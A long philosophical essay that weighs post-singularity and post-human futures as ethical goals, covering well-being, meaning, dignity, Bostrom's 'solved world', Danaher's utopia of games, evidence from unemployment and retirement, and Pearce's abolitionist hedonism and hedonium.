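# Post-singularity and post-human futures as ethical end points: what they imply for meaning, dignity and moral status

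## What a post-human end state is and what it is asked to justify

A post-human end state is a lasting condition of civilization, shaped by beings far more capable than present-day humans, that someone proposes or fears as the final outcome of history. Philosophers, economists, engineers and theologians have described many, including some in which humans live in comfort with nothing left that needs doing and others in which machines inherit the world. An end state becomes an ethical end point when people judge present choices by it, favouring a law or a line of research because it leads towards that state. For example, someone who thinks history ought to end in a galaxy full of happy machines has a reason to speed up AI research, which someone who wants humans to stay in charge does not share.

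### Singularity and posthuman

Many of these futures start from an argument that the British statistician Good (1966) put in its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention humans need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

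The term "singularity" was borrowed from mathematics. Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that John von Neumann had described accelerating progress as approaching an "essential singularity", past which human affairs could not continue as before. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential feature of the singularity. He wrote that it might arise through computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biology, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected existing models of the world to be useless after that.

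The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea of the singularity but defined it more loosely. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes a period of technological change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, and he expects it to end in a merger of people with their technology. The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* gives his date as about 2045. A LessWrong reader, in *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity is Near*, rightly found this definition vaguer than the earlier usage, since fast change need not involve any machine smarter than a person. A definition that keeps what matters in both versions is a hypothesized period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or strange to foresee.

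The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more exact definition of "posthuman" in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). He applies the word to any being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a general central capacity that greatly exceeds the most any current human could reach without new technology. He lists three such capacities: healthspan (staying healthy, active and productive), cognition, and emotion. A woman who is vigorous at 170 but otherwise ordinary counts as posthuman, and so does a mind that thinks thoughts no human could follow. Arguments that work for the first of these beings often fail for the second, so it matters which one a writer has in mind.

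Literary and cultural theorists use "posthuman" in a different sense. Bostrom notes in a footnote that N. Katherine Hayles used "a completely different concept" in 1999. What academics now call critical posthumanism challenges human-centred thought, especially the picture of the human being as a self-contained rational individual set apart from animals and machines. A person can accept that criticism without wanting to live far longer than humans do now.

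### Forecasts and ideals

Writers on these futures often conflate three claims: that a future is likely, that it would be good, and that people should aim at it. A future can be likely without being good. For example, most people who live long enough develop cataracts. That prediction is reliable, and it gives us a reason to train eye surgeons but no reason to welcome cataracts.

Vinge argued that the singularity will happen if it can, because every advance in automation brings such an advantage that a ban only ensures somebody else gets there first. Vinge did not recommend this outcome, and wrote that it could be "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility and perhaps not the most frightening; Vinge also pictured human-level minds working as components inside larger ones, some of them only as signal processors. But Vinge thought people could still steer the outcome, since they set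 the initial conditions.

In his chapter, Kurzweil describes the coming epoch as "neither utopian nor dystopian", but a few paragraphs later he promises that people will transcend the limits of their bodies and brains, gain power over their fates and live as long as they want. Those promises are evaluations, but his evidence consists of growth curves for technology, which can at most support the forecast. Good's paper, by contrast, opens with the statement that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. This is in effect advice to build one, and if the premise were true, it would be sound advice even if the world that followed were rather dismal.

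Even if a posthuman future would be good, it doesn't follow that we should aim at it. Bostrom sorts objections to posthumanity into five levels: it can't be done; it would cost or risk too much; it would be bad for society; posthuman lives would be worse than human ones; and, even if those lives were as good or better, it would be bad for us to become posthuman or to create posthumans. Bostrom's paper addresses only the last two. It defends the modest theses that some possible posthuman lives would be very good and that, for most people now alive, some way of becoming posthuman could be very good. Someone could accept both and still oppose the project because getting there is too dangerous.

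A more radical doubt is whether anyone can evaluate a posthuman future at all. Holm (2016), in *Evaluating the Posthuman Future*, concludes that assessing its ethical desirability is "close to impossible". This matters because an end state can guide action only to the extent that someone can say who lives in it and how. The definition of the singularity gives the doubt some support, since it is awkward to claim both that a period is beyond foresight and that it will be splendid. Bostrom answers that we can imagine at least the less distant possibilities, such as better health, a clearer mind and deeper pleasure in music, and then more of each. He adds that although some pairs of lives may be impossible to compare, others plainly can be compared. That seems right for the woman of 170, but it helps much less with the world Vinge expected, in which pieces of a self can merge, multiply and change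 size to suit the problem at hand. Vinge thought that world too different to fit the usual frame of good and evil.

### What makes a life go well

Judging a future described in that much detail requires some view of well-being, the philosophers' term for how well a life goes for the one living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the standard division of these views into three kinds of theory.

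Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, a pleasure counts for more the longer and more intense it is. Suppose a soul in heaven can choose between eighty years of rich human life and the life of an oyster, which feels a faint pleasure and lasts as long as the soul likes. On Bentham's view, the oyster's life is better if it lasts long enough, yet many people would refuse it at any length. Robert Nozick's experience machine raises a different objection. The machine would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as those of writing a great novel, and you would never know they weren't real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. Hedonists can reply that people who value activities for their own sake end up with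 more pleasure, so the intuition is useful without being true, and the debate has largely stalled at this point.

Desire theorists say that a life goes well when the person gets what he or she wants. This explains what is wrong with life in the experience machine, where the would-be novelist wanted to write a novel but hasn't written one. But people can want odd things, or want too little. An orphan brought up in a monastery may choose to stay because he has no idea what a cook or a gardener does. So many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. John Rawls gave a hard case for this version, a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above everything to count the blades of grass on the college lawns. Desire theorists must either accept that this is the best life for her or give up informed desire as the test. Her case is only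 a curiosity now, but in a future where engineers can decide what a mind will want, they could create billions of minds with desires like hers.

Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Critics call this élitist, and some defenders respond by counting an item only when the person also enjoys or wants it. Perfectionist objective list theorists say that items belong on the list because they perfect human nature, which is a problem when the beings in question no longer have a human nature. Most philosophers assume that one theory of well-being fits every creature whose life can go well or badly, perhaps including AI systems. A minority think humans and non-humans need different theories. If they are right, a future might be excellent by the standard that applies to its inhabitants but look empty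 to us.

### Meaning

People also want their lives to have meaning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007) reports wide agreement that this differs from being happy or behaving well. Mother Teresa's life, as people usually imagine her, gained meaning in ways that reduced her own well-being. Van Gogh's life arguably gained meaning after his death. Meaning comes in degrees, and most philosophers look for it in individual lives, though some still ask whether the human species as a whole has meaning. Religious thinkers often hold that meaning, or at least the greatest kind, requires God or a soul.

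The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) describes three accounts of meaning that do without God. Subjectivists make meaning depend on the person's own attitudes, and objectivists make it depend on the worth of what the person does. The philosopher Susan Wolf requires both. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), she writes that meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person is able to do something about it.

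The case of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill for ever, shows how the accounts of meaning differ. Richard Taylor imagined that the gods relent a little and give Sisyphus a passion for rolling stones. A subjectivist has to say that his life is now meaningful, but Wolf can deny it because the stone-rolling is still worthless. Wolf also disagrees with objectivists, who would find meaning in the life of a surgeon who saves lives for forty years but never cares about any of them. The weak point in Wolf's account is objective worth. *Fitting Fulfilment* (2018), a paper on Wolf's theory, says that the worthy thing must be independent of the person, ground the person's fulfilment, and be recognizable to the person as its source. These conditions don't settle which things are worthy, and a posthuman might recognize some that humans cannot.

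### Dignity and moral status

"Dignity" has two meanings in these debates, which *Dignity and Enhancement* (Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes. Dignity as status is a worth that every person has equally and cannot lose. Dignity as quality is an excellence of character or bearing that comes in degrees. Bostrom draws on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who associated this quality with composure, distance and self-contained serenity, and thought cats had a good deal of it. Guards who strip and mock a prisoner may destroy his composure, but he keeps his dignity as status, which is why the mockery wrongs him.

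The idea of equal status has a long history and a short legal one. Medieval Christians based it on the belief that God made man in his own image. Immanuel Kant based it on the capacity for reason and moral agency, and held that nobody can have more or less of it. Constitutions hardly used the phrase before the Second World War; about four adopted it between 1900 and 1945, and more than 37 between 1945 and 1997. Kant's ground for dignity has two consequences that pull in opposite directions. It seems to leave out small children, and it makes no mention of species, so a machine that could reason and act morally would qualify. (Some critics fear that becoming posthuman would itself be degrading, to which Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, replies that posthumans could have dignity too.)

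A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake. A dog has moral status but a car does not, although wrecking the car may wrong its owner. Ordinary human adults are usually thought to share "full" moral status, and on Bostrom's account every being with full moral status has human rights. Philosophers disagree about whether any being could have a higher status, although the word "full" suggests that none could.

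Moral status is separate from how good or meaningful a life is. A child who dies at fifteen after years of poverty and illness has had a worse life than someone who enjoys eighty good years, but had no less of a claim on others. Kantians and many consequentialists can agree that a person whose life has little meaning has equal moral status, and perhaps a stronger claim to help. So even if posthuman lives would be better than ours, it does not follow that posthumans would have higher moral status.

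### Good from whose standpoint

A claim that a future would be good needs to specify what kind of value it means. Something can be good without being good for the thing that has it, as the serenity of a Vermeer is good but not good for the painting. Impartial value is the value a world has when nobody's person, kind or preferences get special weight. Other judgements are relative to a species. *Will becoming posthuman be like becoming a new species?* (Shores, 2009) discusses Bostrom's example that it would not be good for a clover to grow into a rhododendron. On this view, it might not be good for a human to become something else, even if the new being was doing well. Still other judgements are relative to a valuer. For example, parents have reasons to care for their own children that strangers lack.

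Suppose ten billion happier posthumans painlessly replace ten billion humans. If welfare is all that counts, the new world is impartially better. Someone who loves human beings and wants them to continue to exist may still deplore the replacement, and it is not obvious that they are mistaken. Defenders of replacement will call this attachment a bias, while opponents will say that valuing anything starts from such attachments.

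Anyone who offers an end state as a goal therefore has to answer several questions. Who exists in it: humans, altered humans, copies of human minds, machines, or some mixture? What do they value, and did they arrive at those values themselves or did somebody build them in? What, if anything, gives their lives meaning? Whose interests count, and how much? What happens to the humans who are alive when the change begins? Vinge answered the last question for the best case, in which humans would become their own successors and those who preferred to stay as they were would be treated kindly, perhaps even given the appearance of being the masters.

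## Bostrom's solved world: meaning when human effort is no longer needed

In Vinge's best case, people who stay as they are would live in comfort, but nobody would need them for anything. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks whether people in that position could still have good and meaningful lives. He assumes a "solved world" in which people have built superintelligence safely and use its powers well, human labour is obsolete, and human nature itself has become malleable. Bostrom hedges a good deal in the book, which consists mostly of lectures that an older version of himself gives to students. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), he said that he was not trying to sell utopia, and that living well there might mean giving up some familiar values.

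### From better government to a plastic world

Bostrom ranks utopias by how much they would solve, and Smith describes five levels of this ranking in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*. At the lowest level, people still work and face scarcity, but they live under better laws and customs, such as feminist or Marxist ones. A post-scarcity utopia has plenty of resources, though people must work to make use of them. In a post-work utopia, machines do that work, and nobody has to sell their labour. In a post-instrumental utopia, no practical result depends on human effort. Smith's example is Bill Gates, who doesn't have to work but does have to brush his teeth and go to the gym. In a post-instrumental world, his teeth would be clean before he noticed, and a pill or a swarm of nanobots would keep him fit. In a plastic utopia, the highest level, people can also reshape their own bodies, memories and moods.

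Even a plastic world would leave some wants unmet. Two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world can't both have it. Bostrom thinks such wants help explain why John Maynard Keynes was wrong about work. Almost a century ago, Keynes predicted that in a hundred years people would be four to eight times richer and would scarcely need to work. Bostrom estimates that people work perhaps a quarter less than they did then, and they have spent most of the gain on consumption, much of it to outdo the neighbours. He still expects them to stop working in a solved world. They may want more money, but they won't be able to earn it once AI does every job better and more cheaply. The exceptions are jobs in which customers insist on a human being. Bostrom's examples in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025) are priests, prostitutes and politicians.

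### Why leisure is at risk as well as work

Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy". According to Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers this a relatively superficial problem with a fairly ordinary solution, a culture that teaches people to enjoy conversation, sport, nature and the arts. He worries more about "deep redundancy", in which people lose their reasons for leisure activities too. Much of what people do in their free time is unpaid work for themselves. Someone may go running to get fit, but nanobots could condition her body while she sleeps. AI could also edit Italian into the brain of someone who would otherwise have to study in order to speak it.

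Raising a child is a harder case. Suppose a robot changes nappies, teaches and comforts better than any parent. A father who reads to his daughter at bedtime wants her to learn to read and to sleep well, but the robot is better at helping with both, so his concern for her gives him a reason to let the robot read to her instead. He also enjoys reading to her, which is still a reason to do it, although he could now get as much enjoyment from a walk or a small adjustment to his brain. He likes to be needed, but he would have to give her second-best care in order to feel useful. He also wants the two of them to know each other, and the robot can't do that for him. Bostrom told Bi that even if a surrogate looked just like the parent and nobody noticed the switch, the value of continuing that relationship would be lost. So reading at bedtime still has a point, though it is less clear that changing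 nappies does. The writer Chace notes in his account of the book that parenthood could not fill a life that lasted for centuries.

The example suggests a test for when effort is redundant. A machine can produce the result the father wants, such as a clean nappy, unless he has to mention himself to describe that result.

### Five lines of defence

Bostrom compares necessity to an exoskeleton that holds a human life in shape. Without needs such as paying rent and brushing their teeth, people might turn into "contented pleasure blobs". He asks what could give them structure instead, beginning with what he thinks a solved world could most easily supply.

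Bostrom starts with pleasure, which he finds intellectually dull but thinks might be the most important item of all. He suspects that people who sneer at it would change their minds after trying it. If hedonists are right about well-being, the argument could stop here. But pleasure alone would not satisfy anyone who would refuse Nozick's experience machine, since a person in bliss need not know anything, love anyone or do anything.

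Bostrom then adds "experience texture", meaning that the pleasure comes from contemplating something such as beauty, truth or goodness, as in some traditional pictures of heaven. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, suggests in his *Book Review* that utopians could acquire the refinement of a great literary critic and spend eternity having perceptive opinions about great books. This brings back knowledge and appreciation, which appear on most objective lists. If the books are real, it also restores the contact with the world that Nozick's machine lacks, although the utopian is still only an observer.

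Bostrom suggests that people could occupy themselves with activities they value for their own sake, which he calls autotelic. A woman who plays the piano because she loves playing keeps her skill and her absorption in the music even when a machine plays better. Other pastimes are more vulnerable than they look, because the pleasure of doing them depends partly on achieving something. A man who grows vegetables may love digging, but he might love it less if he could have perfect carrots without it.

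Artificial purpose adds difficulty and the risk of failure. A golfer adopts the arbitrary goal of getting a ball into eighteen holes without carrying it there. Utopians could set themselves similar goals that forbid asking the AI for help. Alexander points out that climbers already accept such a restriction, since a helicopter could take them up a mountain but everyone knows that would be cheating. But artificial purpose can't provide importance, because nothing bad happens to anyone if the golfer misses.

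Bostrom looks to other people and to traditions for purposes that matter to somebody else. Suppose Anna cares about Ben's wishes, and Ben wants her to do something herself. Anna then has a real reason to do it, and no machine can do it for her. The father at bedtime and a friend's wedding speech are both examples. Religious rituals also work this way, since a congregation that sent robots to perform its rites would not have kept its tradition going.

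This proposal is weak when people create such wishes on purpose. Alexander imagines a man who pledges to be miserable unless a friend climbs Everest, so that the friend has a reason to climb it, and calls this sort of thing "a little gimmicky". He is right, because the man could have spared them both the trouble by not making the pledge. The friend's purpose is as artificial as the golfer's. A grandmother's hope that her descendants would remember her is different, because she did not form it to keep them busy and only they can fulfil it. Bostrom expects people in a solved world to give more weight to such reasons, which he calls "quiet values" and compares to stars that nobody can see by day. These values may well be real, but they matter much less than curing a disease, and they last only as long as people still want things from one another instead of from machines.

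### Interest, fulfilment, purpose and meaning

The complaint that utopia would be meaningless often combines several complaints, one of which is that it would be dull. People who can adjust their own minds could easily stop feeling bored, but Chace notes Bostrom's point that they could not make their lives less boring in the same way. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a man called Peer rewires his brain to delight in carving chair legs and carves hundreds of thousands of them, so his life is extremely boring even though he never feels bored.

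How serious this is depends partly on the scale. According to *New Book Summary*, a digest of the book, Bostrom thinks that almost nobody adds anything interesting to the universe as a whole, and that at smaller scales this doesn't matter. He also points out that people want good lives more than they want dramatic stories. Some goods also keep their value when repeated. Bostrom suggests that Shakespeare may be exhausted after a few decades of study, but that the 162,330th cup of tea, on one's 200th birthday, may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. He told Bi that ignorance might become scarce in a very long life, so people might save a mystery for a special occasion, like a rare champagne. But if someone puts off an answer the AI could give today, the search for it becomes an artificial purpose.

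A solved world could offer plenty of fulfilment, in the ordinary sense of developing and using one's abilities. With enhanced minds and well-designed challenges, people might use far more of their capacities than nearly anyone does now. But someone who installs a skill skips the process of developing it. Bostrom compares the slowing of growth to growing up. He tells his students that a toy xylophone offered them more novelty at age one than his lectures can now, but adults have the compensation of thinking at a higher level. Peer is a warning here too, because he feels completely fulfilled by making chair legs that, on Wolf's view, don't merit it.

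The most direct threat from a solved world is to purpose, which Bostrom describes as something worthwhile that takes effort over time and draws on a person's various abilities. Artificial purposes fit this description, except that they are arguably not worthwhile.

Meaning might survive without purpose, depending on which theory of meaning is right. Bostrom tests his utopia against philosopher Thaddeus Metz's view that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. Hammerton reports that Bostrom concedes utopians would fail this condition if their efforts were entirely redundant. But they could still love and appreciate the good around them, and would have better opportunities to do so than anyone has now. Bostrom asks why that is not enough. His own theory locates meaning in an "encompassing transcendental purpose", which absorbs much of a person's time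 and energy and serves something beyond everyday life. It does not require the person to produce anything good.

Wolf requires both love of value and activity that produces it, so she would deny full meaning to the surgeon who saves lives without caring about them and to Bostrom's utopians, who love value but don't produce it. Whether utopians could meet her requirement depends on whether ties to family, friends and tradition leave them enough to do. Bostrom's account largely avoids this problem, which is a reason to want an independent argument for that account.

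### Whether the gains make up for the loss

Hammerton's main complaint is that the book shows that one plausible theory allows meaning in utopia but doesn't defend that theory against its rivals. He also objects that Bostrom suggests pleasure and beauty might make up for a shortage of meaning without explaining how to weigh them against it. Bostrom could reply that some comparisons don't require such weighing. In the podcast he says that removing the miseries of present human and animal life might by itself be reason enough. That answers people who prefer the present world, but not those who would prefer a less advanced post-work society with excellent medicine, where people still learn Italian and cook dinner for themselves. Such a society could also remove most of the misery, so choosing between it and Bostrom's solved world would require the weighing that Hammerton finds missing.

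Alexander doubts that pursuits such as sport and religion would provide much meaning in a solved world, even on their own terms. If scientists fully understood genetics and training, a computer could tell each weightlifter exactly what she would lift in two years' time, and whoever never missed a training session would win. Once athletes had robot bodies, the richest would buy the best one. If superintelligent minds worked out which religion was true, going to church could become like paying taxes, and if they found that atheism was true, there would be no point in going.

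These objections apply more to spectators than to participants. Most people who run marathons already know that they won't win, and roughly how long they will take. Many religious rituals bind a family or a people together whatever the facts about God, though a believer will think this misses the point. Alexander himself prefers zones where utopia is suspended and a climber who falls into a crevasse really dies, an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing. The danger there is real, but the climber has still chosen it for its own sake, and the idea leaves open whether rescuers should come if the climber begs for them.

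Alexander also offers Bostrom some support, saying that most people today don't transform society or pursue a great mission, and could live without doing so in utopia too. But this sets too high a standard for making a difference. A nurse or a bus driver makes an unspectacular difference to dozens of strangers every day, and in a solved world they would no longer do so.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that such a world could exist and finds it hard to care what people like Bostrom would do there. He would rather know what the vastly more capable creatures would do, and he expects the values of the future to be as strange as its technology. He complains that Bostrom says little about honour, conquest or having descendants as numerous as the stars. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* similarly calls it a fantasy that humans would keep their present biology and desires in a plastic universe.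 These points are strong as forecasts, but Bostrom can answer that he is asking whether a life of this kind would be good. That answer works less well if the solved world is used as a goal, because people aiming at it would need some reason to think that beings who care about its goods would be there to enjoy them.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes the argument more precise in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025). Evolution needs only inherited traits that affect how fast their bearers reproduce, and a single AI that copies itself is enough to start it. Its descendants will multiply until they run into limits, since even a civilization that expands at nearly the speed of light has finite energy. Someone who wants to turn a mountain into candy will then have to compete with ten thousand other superintelligences that have different plans for it, so nobody would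 lack things to strive for. Schwitzgebel thinks futures without this competition would be unstable, and Bostrom, by Smith's account, holds that utopia would require worldwide population control. But competition would restore purpose mainly to those who can compete, and an unenhanced human would have as little chance against a superintelligence in this struggle as in the search for new mathematics.

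Other philosophers have considered a version of the problem that doesn't require technology as advanced as nanobots. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Harvey Lederman (2026) describes fits of dread, about once a week, at the thought that everyone will someday lose their jobs. *All Play and No Work?* (2025), a paper in the *Journal of Ethics*, argues that AI threatens research and art in a way it doesn't threaten drudgery, because people find these activities valuable in themselves. If AI does them better, people will have less incentive to learn them, and humanity may lose the skills. Even for those who carry on, the mere existence of the machines would undermine the meaning of their work. The paper concludes that this gives people some reason to slow AI down.

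The climber and the helicopter seem to show that an activity can't be ruined just because a better method exists. But nobody is waiting for the climber to reach the top, while patients are waiting for a cancer researcher's results. A researcher who insisted on working by hand when a machine could finish the job that day would be doing something close to wrong. Painters are in a stronger position because, as Bostrom says, the significance of an artwork often depends on who made it and why. The argument is strongest for research that other people need and weakest for art, although a painter who hoped to contribute to the history of painting might be troubled by it too.

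Cordasco and Véliz propose a thought experiment about whether people shielded from job-destroying technology could still form self-esteem. That seems doubtful, at least if they knew they were being shielded. If a society protected human research by banning faster machines, for example, a scientist who knew her laboratory survived only because of the ban would have trouble believing that the world needed her results.

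Optimists often reply that people who lose meaningful work can find the same goods in other, perhaps better, activities. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, answers that activities become meaningful to people through their history with them, so some losses have no replacement even when alternatives are plentiful. A sixty-year-old violin maker who has to stop after thirty years can take up sailing, but will not have the same history with it. This argument is persuasive for people who live through the change, but less so for those born afterwards, who will form attachments to the activities available to them.

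Some work might remain even then. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) proposes that people who delegate most tasks would still need to be able to set goals, give reasons, challenge results, refuse or revise the arrangement, and take part in it. The proposal is normative, and the paper offers no validated way to measure these five capacities. If it is right, learning keeps a practical use, because a person can't stand behind a decision she doesn't understand. Alexander remarks that Bostrom barely touches on politics, and this may be the largest gap in the picture of a world with nothing left to do. Somebody would have to decide about the climber in the crevasse, and if an AI did, people would no longer be governing themselves.

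### Danaher and the utopia of games

The philosopher John Danaher gives games a much larger role. In *Automation and Utopia is now available*, which introduces his 2019 book, he argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they don't always notice, and that society should hasten its end. But he thinks automation outside work is dangerous, because it undermines achievement, distracts and manipulates people, and makes the world harder to understand. The Dublin Review of Books reports that Danaher rejects a "cyborg utopia", in which people merge with machines to keep up with them, because it would make people too dependent on technology and keep them at work. He prefers a "virtual utopia" in which people devote themselves to games.

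He takes the idea from *The Grasshopper*, a dialogue by the philosopher Bernard Suits about a world where mind-reading machines grant every wish. For Suits, playing a game means voluntarily accepting artificial obstacles on the way to an arbitrary goal. In *The Utopia of Games*, Danaher (2018) argues that because every obstacle in Suits's world is artificial, someone there who builds her own house or does scientific research is playing a game. Danaher calls these "games by default" and contrasts them with chess or football, which are "games by design".

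Christopher Yorke objects that nobody can say what games the utopians would play, since the games must be neither immoral nor boring. Yorke rules out boxing and Diplomacy as immoral, and noughts and crosses and snakes and ladders as boring. Yorke thinks even chess would become boring with unlimited time to study it. Danaher has good replies to this. Doctors in utopia could repair the boxers, deceiving people in Diplomacy is hardly lying when everyone expects it, and players who tire of one game can move on to another. A machine's solution to a game may also be beyond human understanding, so the game would remain unsolved for humans. Yorke also argues that a creature without practical needs would no longer be human, so humans can't understand its utopia. But players in a utopia of games could still have practical needs, such as hunger.

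*Games and the Good Life* describes a dispute about why games are valuable. Thomas Hurka thinks the basic good in games is achievement, while John Tasioulas thinks it is play. Bostrom's utopia already had plenty of enjoyable activity but was short of achievement, so games would supply something scarce there if Hurka is right, but not if Tasioulas is.

The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Work, Play, Reality* disagrees with Hurka. It suggests that factory workers who kick a ball about in their lunch break get fun from it, not athletic achievement. The achievement of a nurse or a plumber depends on the value of what they bring about, and putting a ball in a hole has almost none. This seems right about nurses but too strict about games, since a grandmaster has surely achieved something. Still, a life of games would contain only the grandmaster's kind of achievement. Knell and Rüther's *Artificial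 intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* agrees with Danaher that automation takes away achievement, but rejects his game-like remedy. It holds that a life without paid work can be meaningful enough in other ways. That is closer to Bostrom, who treats games as one support among several.

### Evidence from lives without necessary work

Nobody has lived in a solved world, but some people have lost their work, or found that a machine did it better. *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, is the best-known study of unemployment. It describes an Austrian village of about 1,500 people whose textile factory closed in 1929 and 1930. The research team visited homes, collected diaries of how people spent their days, and watched how fast they walked down the main street. About three-quarters of the families had nobody in regular work. The villagers had far more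 free time, yet they borrowed about half as many library books in 1931 as in 1929, even though the library had dropped its fee. The team examined 100 families closely and judged 16 unbroken, 48 resigned, 11 in despair and 25 apathetic.

The study shows that free time alone doesn't produce a flourishing intellectual life, which seems to count against a leisure culture. But it can't separate the effect of having nothing necessary to do from the effects of hunger and shame. The villagers were very poor, with an average of 34 schillings a month for each adult or equivalent in the unbroken families and 19 in the apathetic ones. They also lived among people who regarded unemployment as a misfortune, and most of them wanted their jobs back.

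*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) offers retired people, who usually have an income and face no stigma for not working, as an example of how people might find purpose in an AI future. In a 2021 study, Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans used survey data on about 8,000 older Americans to test how retirement affects sense of purpose. People often retire because they are ill, which would distort a simple comparison, so the researchers used the ages at which Americans qualify for a state pension to isolate the effect of retirement. Sense of purpose rose after retirement, mainly among poorer people who had left jobs they disliked, which fits Danaher's claim that work is bad for many of those who do it. But a retired bus driver may have grandchildren who need collecting from school, and can look back on forty years of being useful. Someone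 born into a solved world would have neither. A survey of how purposeful people feel also doesn't measure whether their purposes are worth having.

Chess comes closer to the case of a machine that outperforms everyone. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and any phone can now beat any human. Yet the game is more popular than ever, and the website Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022. Evidence from Go counts against the fear that people will lose their skills. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million moves made by professional players between 1950 and 2021, and reported in 2023 that the players made better and more original moves after superhuman programs arrived. But Lee Sedol, who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later, explaining that even the top human player could no longer be the best. Overall, these cases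 support Bostrom on artificial purpose. They don't help much with the nurse, because chess and Go were never needed in the way nursing is.

Mathematics is a harder case because mathematicians compete, like chess players, but also produce knowledge that others want. Suppose an AI proves a conjecture that a mathematician has tried to prove for ten years. She gets her answer sooner if she wanted to know whether it was true, but if she hoped to be the one who proved it, she has lost the chance for good, whereas a beaten chess player can start another game.

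A mathematician's work would not automatically become a game as long as other people needed her to check, simplify and explain a machine's proof. If machines did all that better too, she could still enjoy understanding the proof, which is part of what Bostrom calls experience texture. That might satisfy someone near the end of a career more easily than a student deciding whether to begin one.

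## Futures engineered for maximum pleasure

A hedonist would tell that student not to worry, so long as she can be just as happy doing something else. Bostrom treats pleasure as one of several things that could support a good life in a solved world, but other writers have proposed futures centered on it. Two of these are easy to confuse because both involve bliss. The British philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering while people and animals go on living recognizable lives. Supporters of hedonium would arrange matter to produce as much pleasure as possible, even if no recognizable person or animal was there to feel it.

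### Pearce and the gradients of bliss

In his 1995 manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* (HedWeb), Pearce predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will abolish suffering in all sentient life. On his account, pain and misery exist because they helped our ancestors to pass on their genes. They are still useful, since someone who felt no pain might leave her hand on a hot stove. Pearce would use "gradients of bliss", or differences in the intensity of well-being, to serve the same purpose.

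If human moods now range from −10 to +10, Pearce would shift the whole range upwards, perhaps to between +70 and +100. Someone who touched a hot stove would drop from 90 to 75 and pull her hand away, because 75 is worse than 90, though far better than anything people feel today. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce (2019) argues that intelligence requires this sensitivity to good and bad, so he does not want constant maximum pleasure. A civilization with uniform happiness could get "stuck in a rut", as HedWeb puts it, and stop learning. In HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism*, he rejects the common comparison of his plans to a laboratory rat that keeps stimulating its own pleasure centres, calling it a morally catastrophic misconception of the options.

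Pearce offers a practical and a moral argument for the project. The practical argument is that people spend much of their lives trying to be happy and often fail, so they should welcome a method that works. This argument is weaker than it looks because people want many things besides feeling happy, but people could still have those things in Pearce's world. A father could still want his daughter to learn to read, and be happier when she did. The moral argument comes from Pearce's negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering takes priority over creating happiness.

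A harder problem is whether people's feelings would fit the facts. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick wrote that we want our emotions to be fitting, and want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". A widow in Pearce's world would feel better at her husband's funeral than any bride feels today. Pearce can reply that it would still be the worst day of her life and that she would have done anything to prevent his death. That would preserve the information in grief, but some people would be appalled to learn that they would enjoy a spouse's funeral. This seems a real drawback, though a small one compared with the good of ending torture and severe depression. It is a reason to abolish the worst suffering first and to reconsider before abolishing grief.

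### From hedonism to hedonium

Hedonium is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. Pablo, in *Hedonium*, traces the term to a 2012 essay by the researcher Carl Shulman. "Utilitronium" often means the same thing, but can refer to whatever is most valuable under a particular theory. A collection of quotations also titled *Hedonium* includes Bostrom's 2014 account of how an AI with hedonism as its final goal might make it. The AI would run euphoric digital minds and, to save resources, leave out every faculty that pleasure doesn't require. For example, it might drop memory and keep only the reward circuitry.

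Few people find this attractive, but it follows from premises that many people find plausible one at a time:

1. Hedonism: pleasure is the only thing that is good for anyone in itself, and pain is the only thing that is bad.
2. Welfarism: how good a world is depends only on how well things go for the beings in it.
3. Aggregation: the value of a world is the sum of all the pleasure in it minus the sum of all the pain, no matter who feels them or whether those beings exist yet.
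4. Maximization: people ought to bring about the best world they can.
5. Efficiency: matter and energy yield the most pleasure when they produce pleasure and nothing else, without persons, projects or relationships.
6. Therefore, people ought to turn all the matter they can reach, including themselves, into hedonium.

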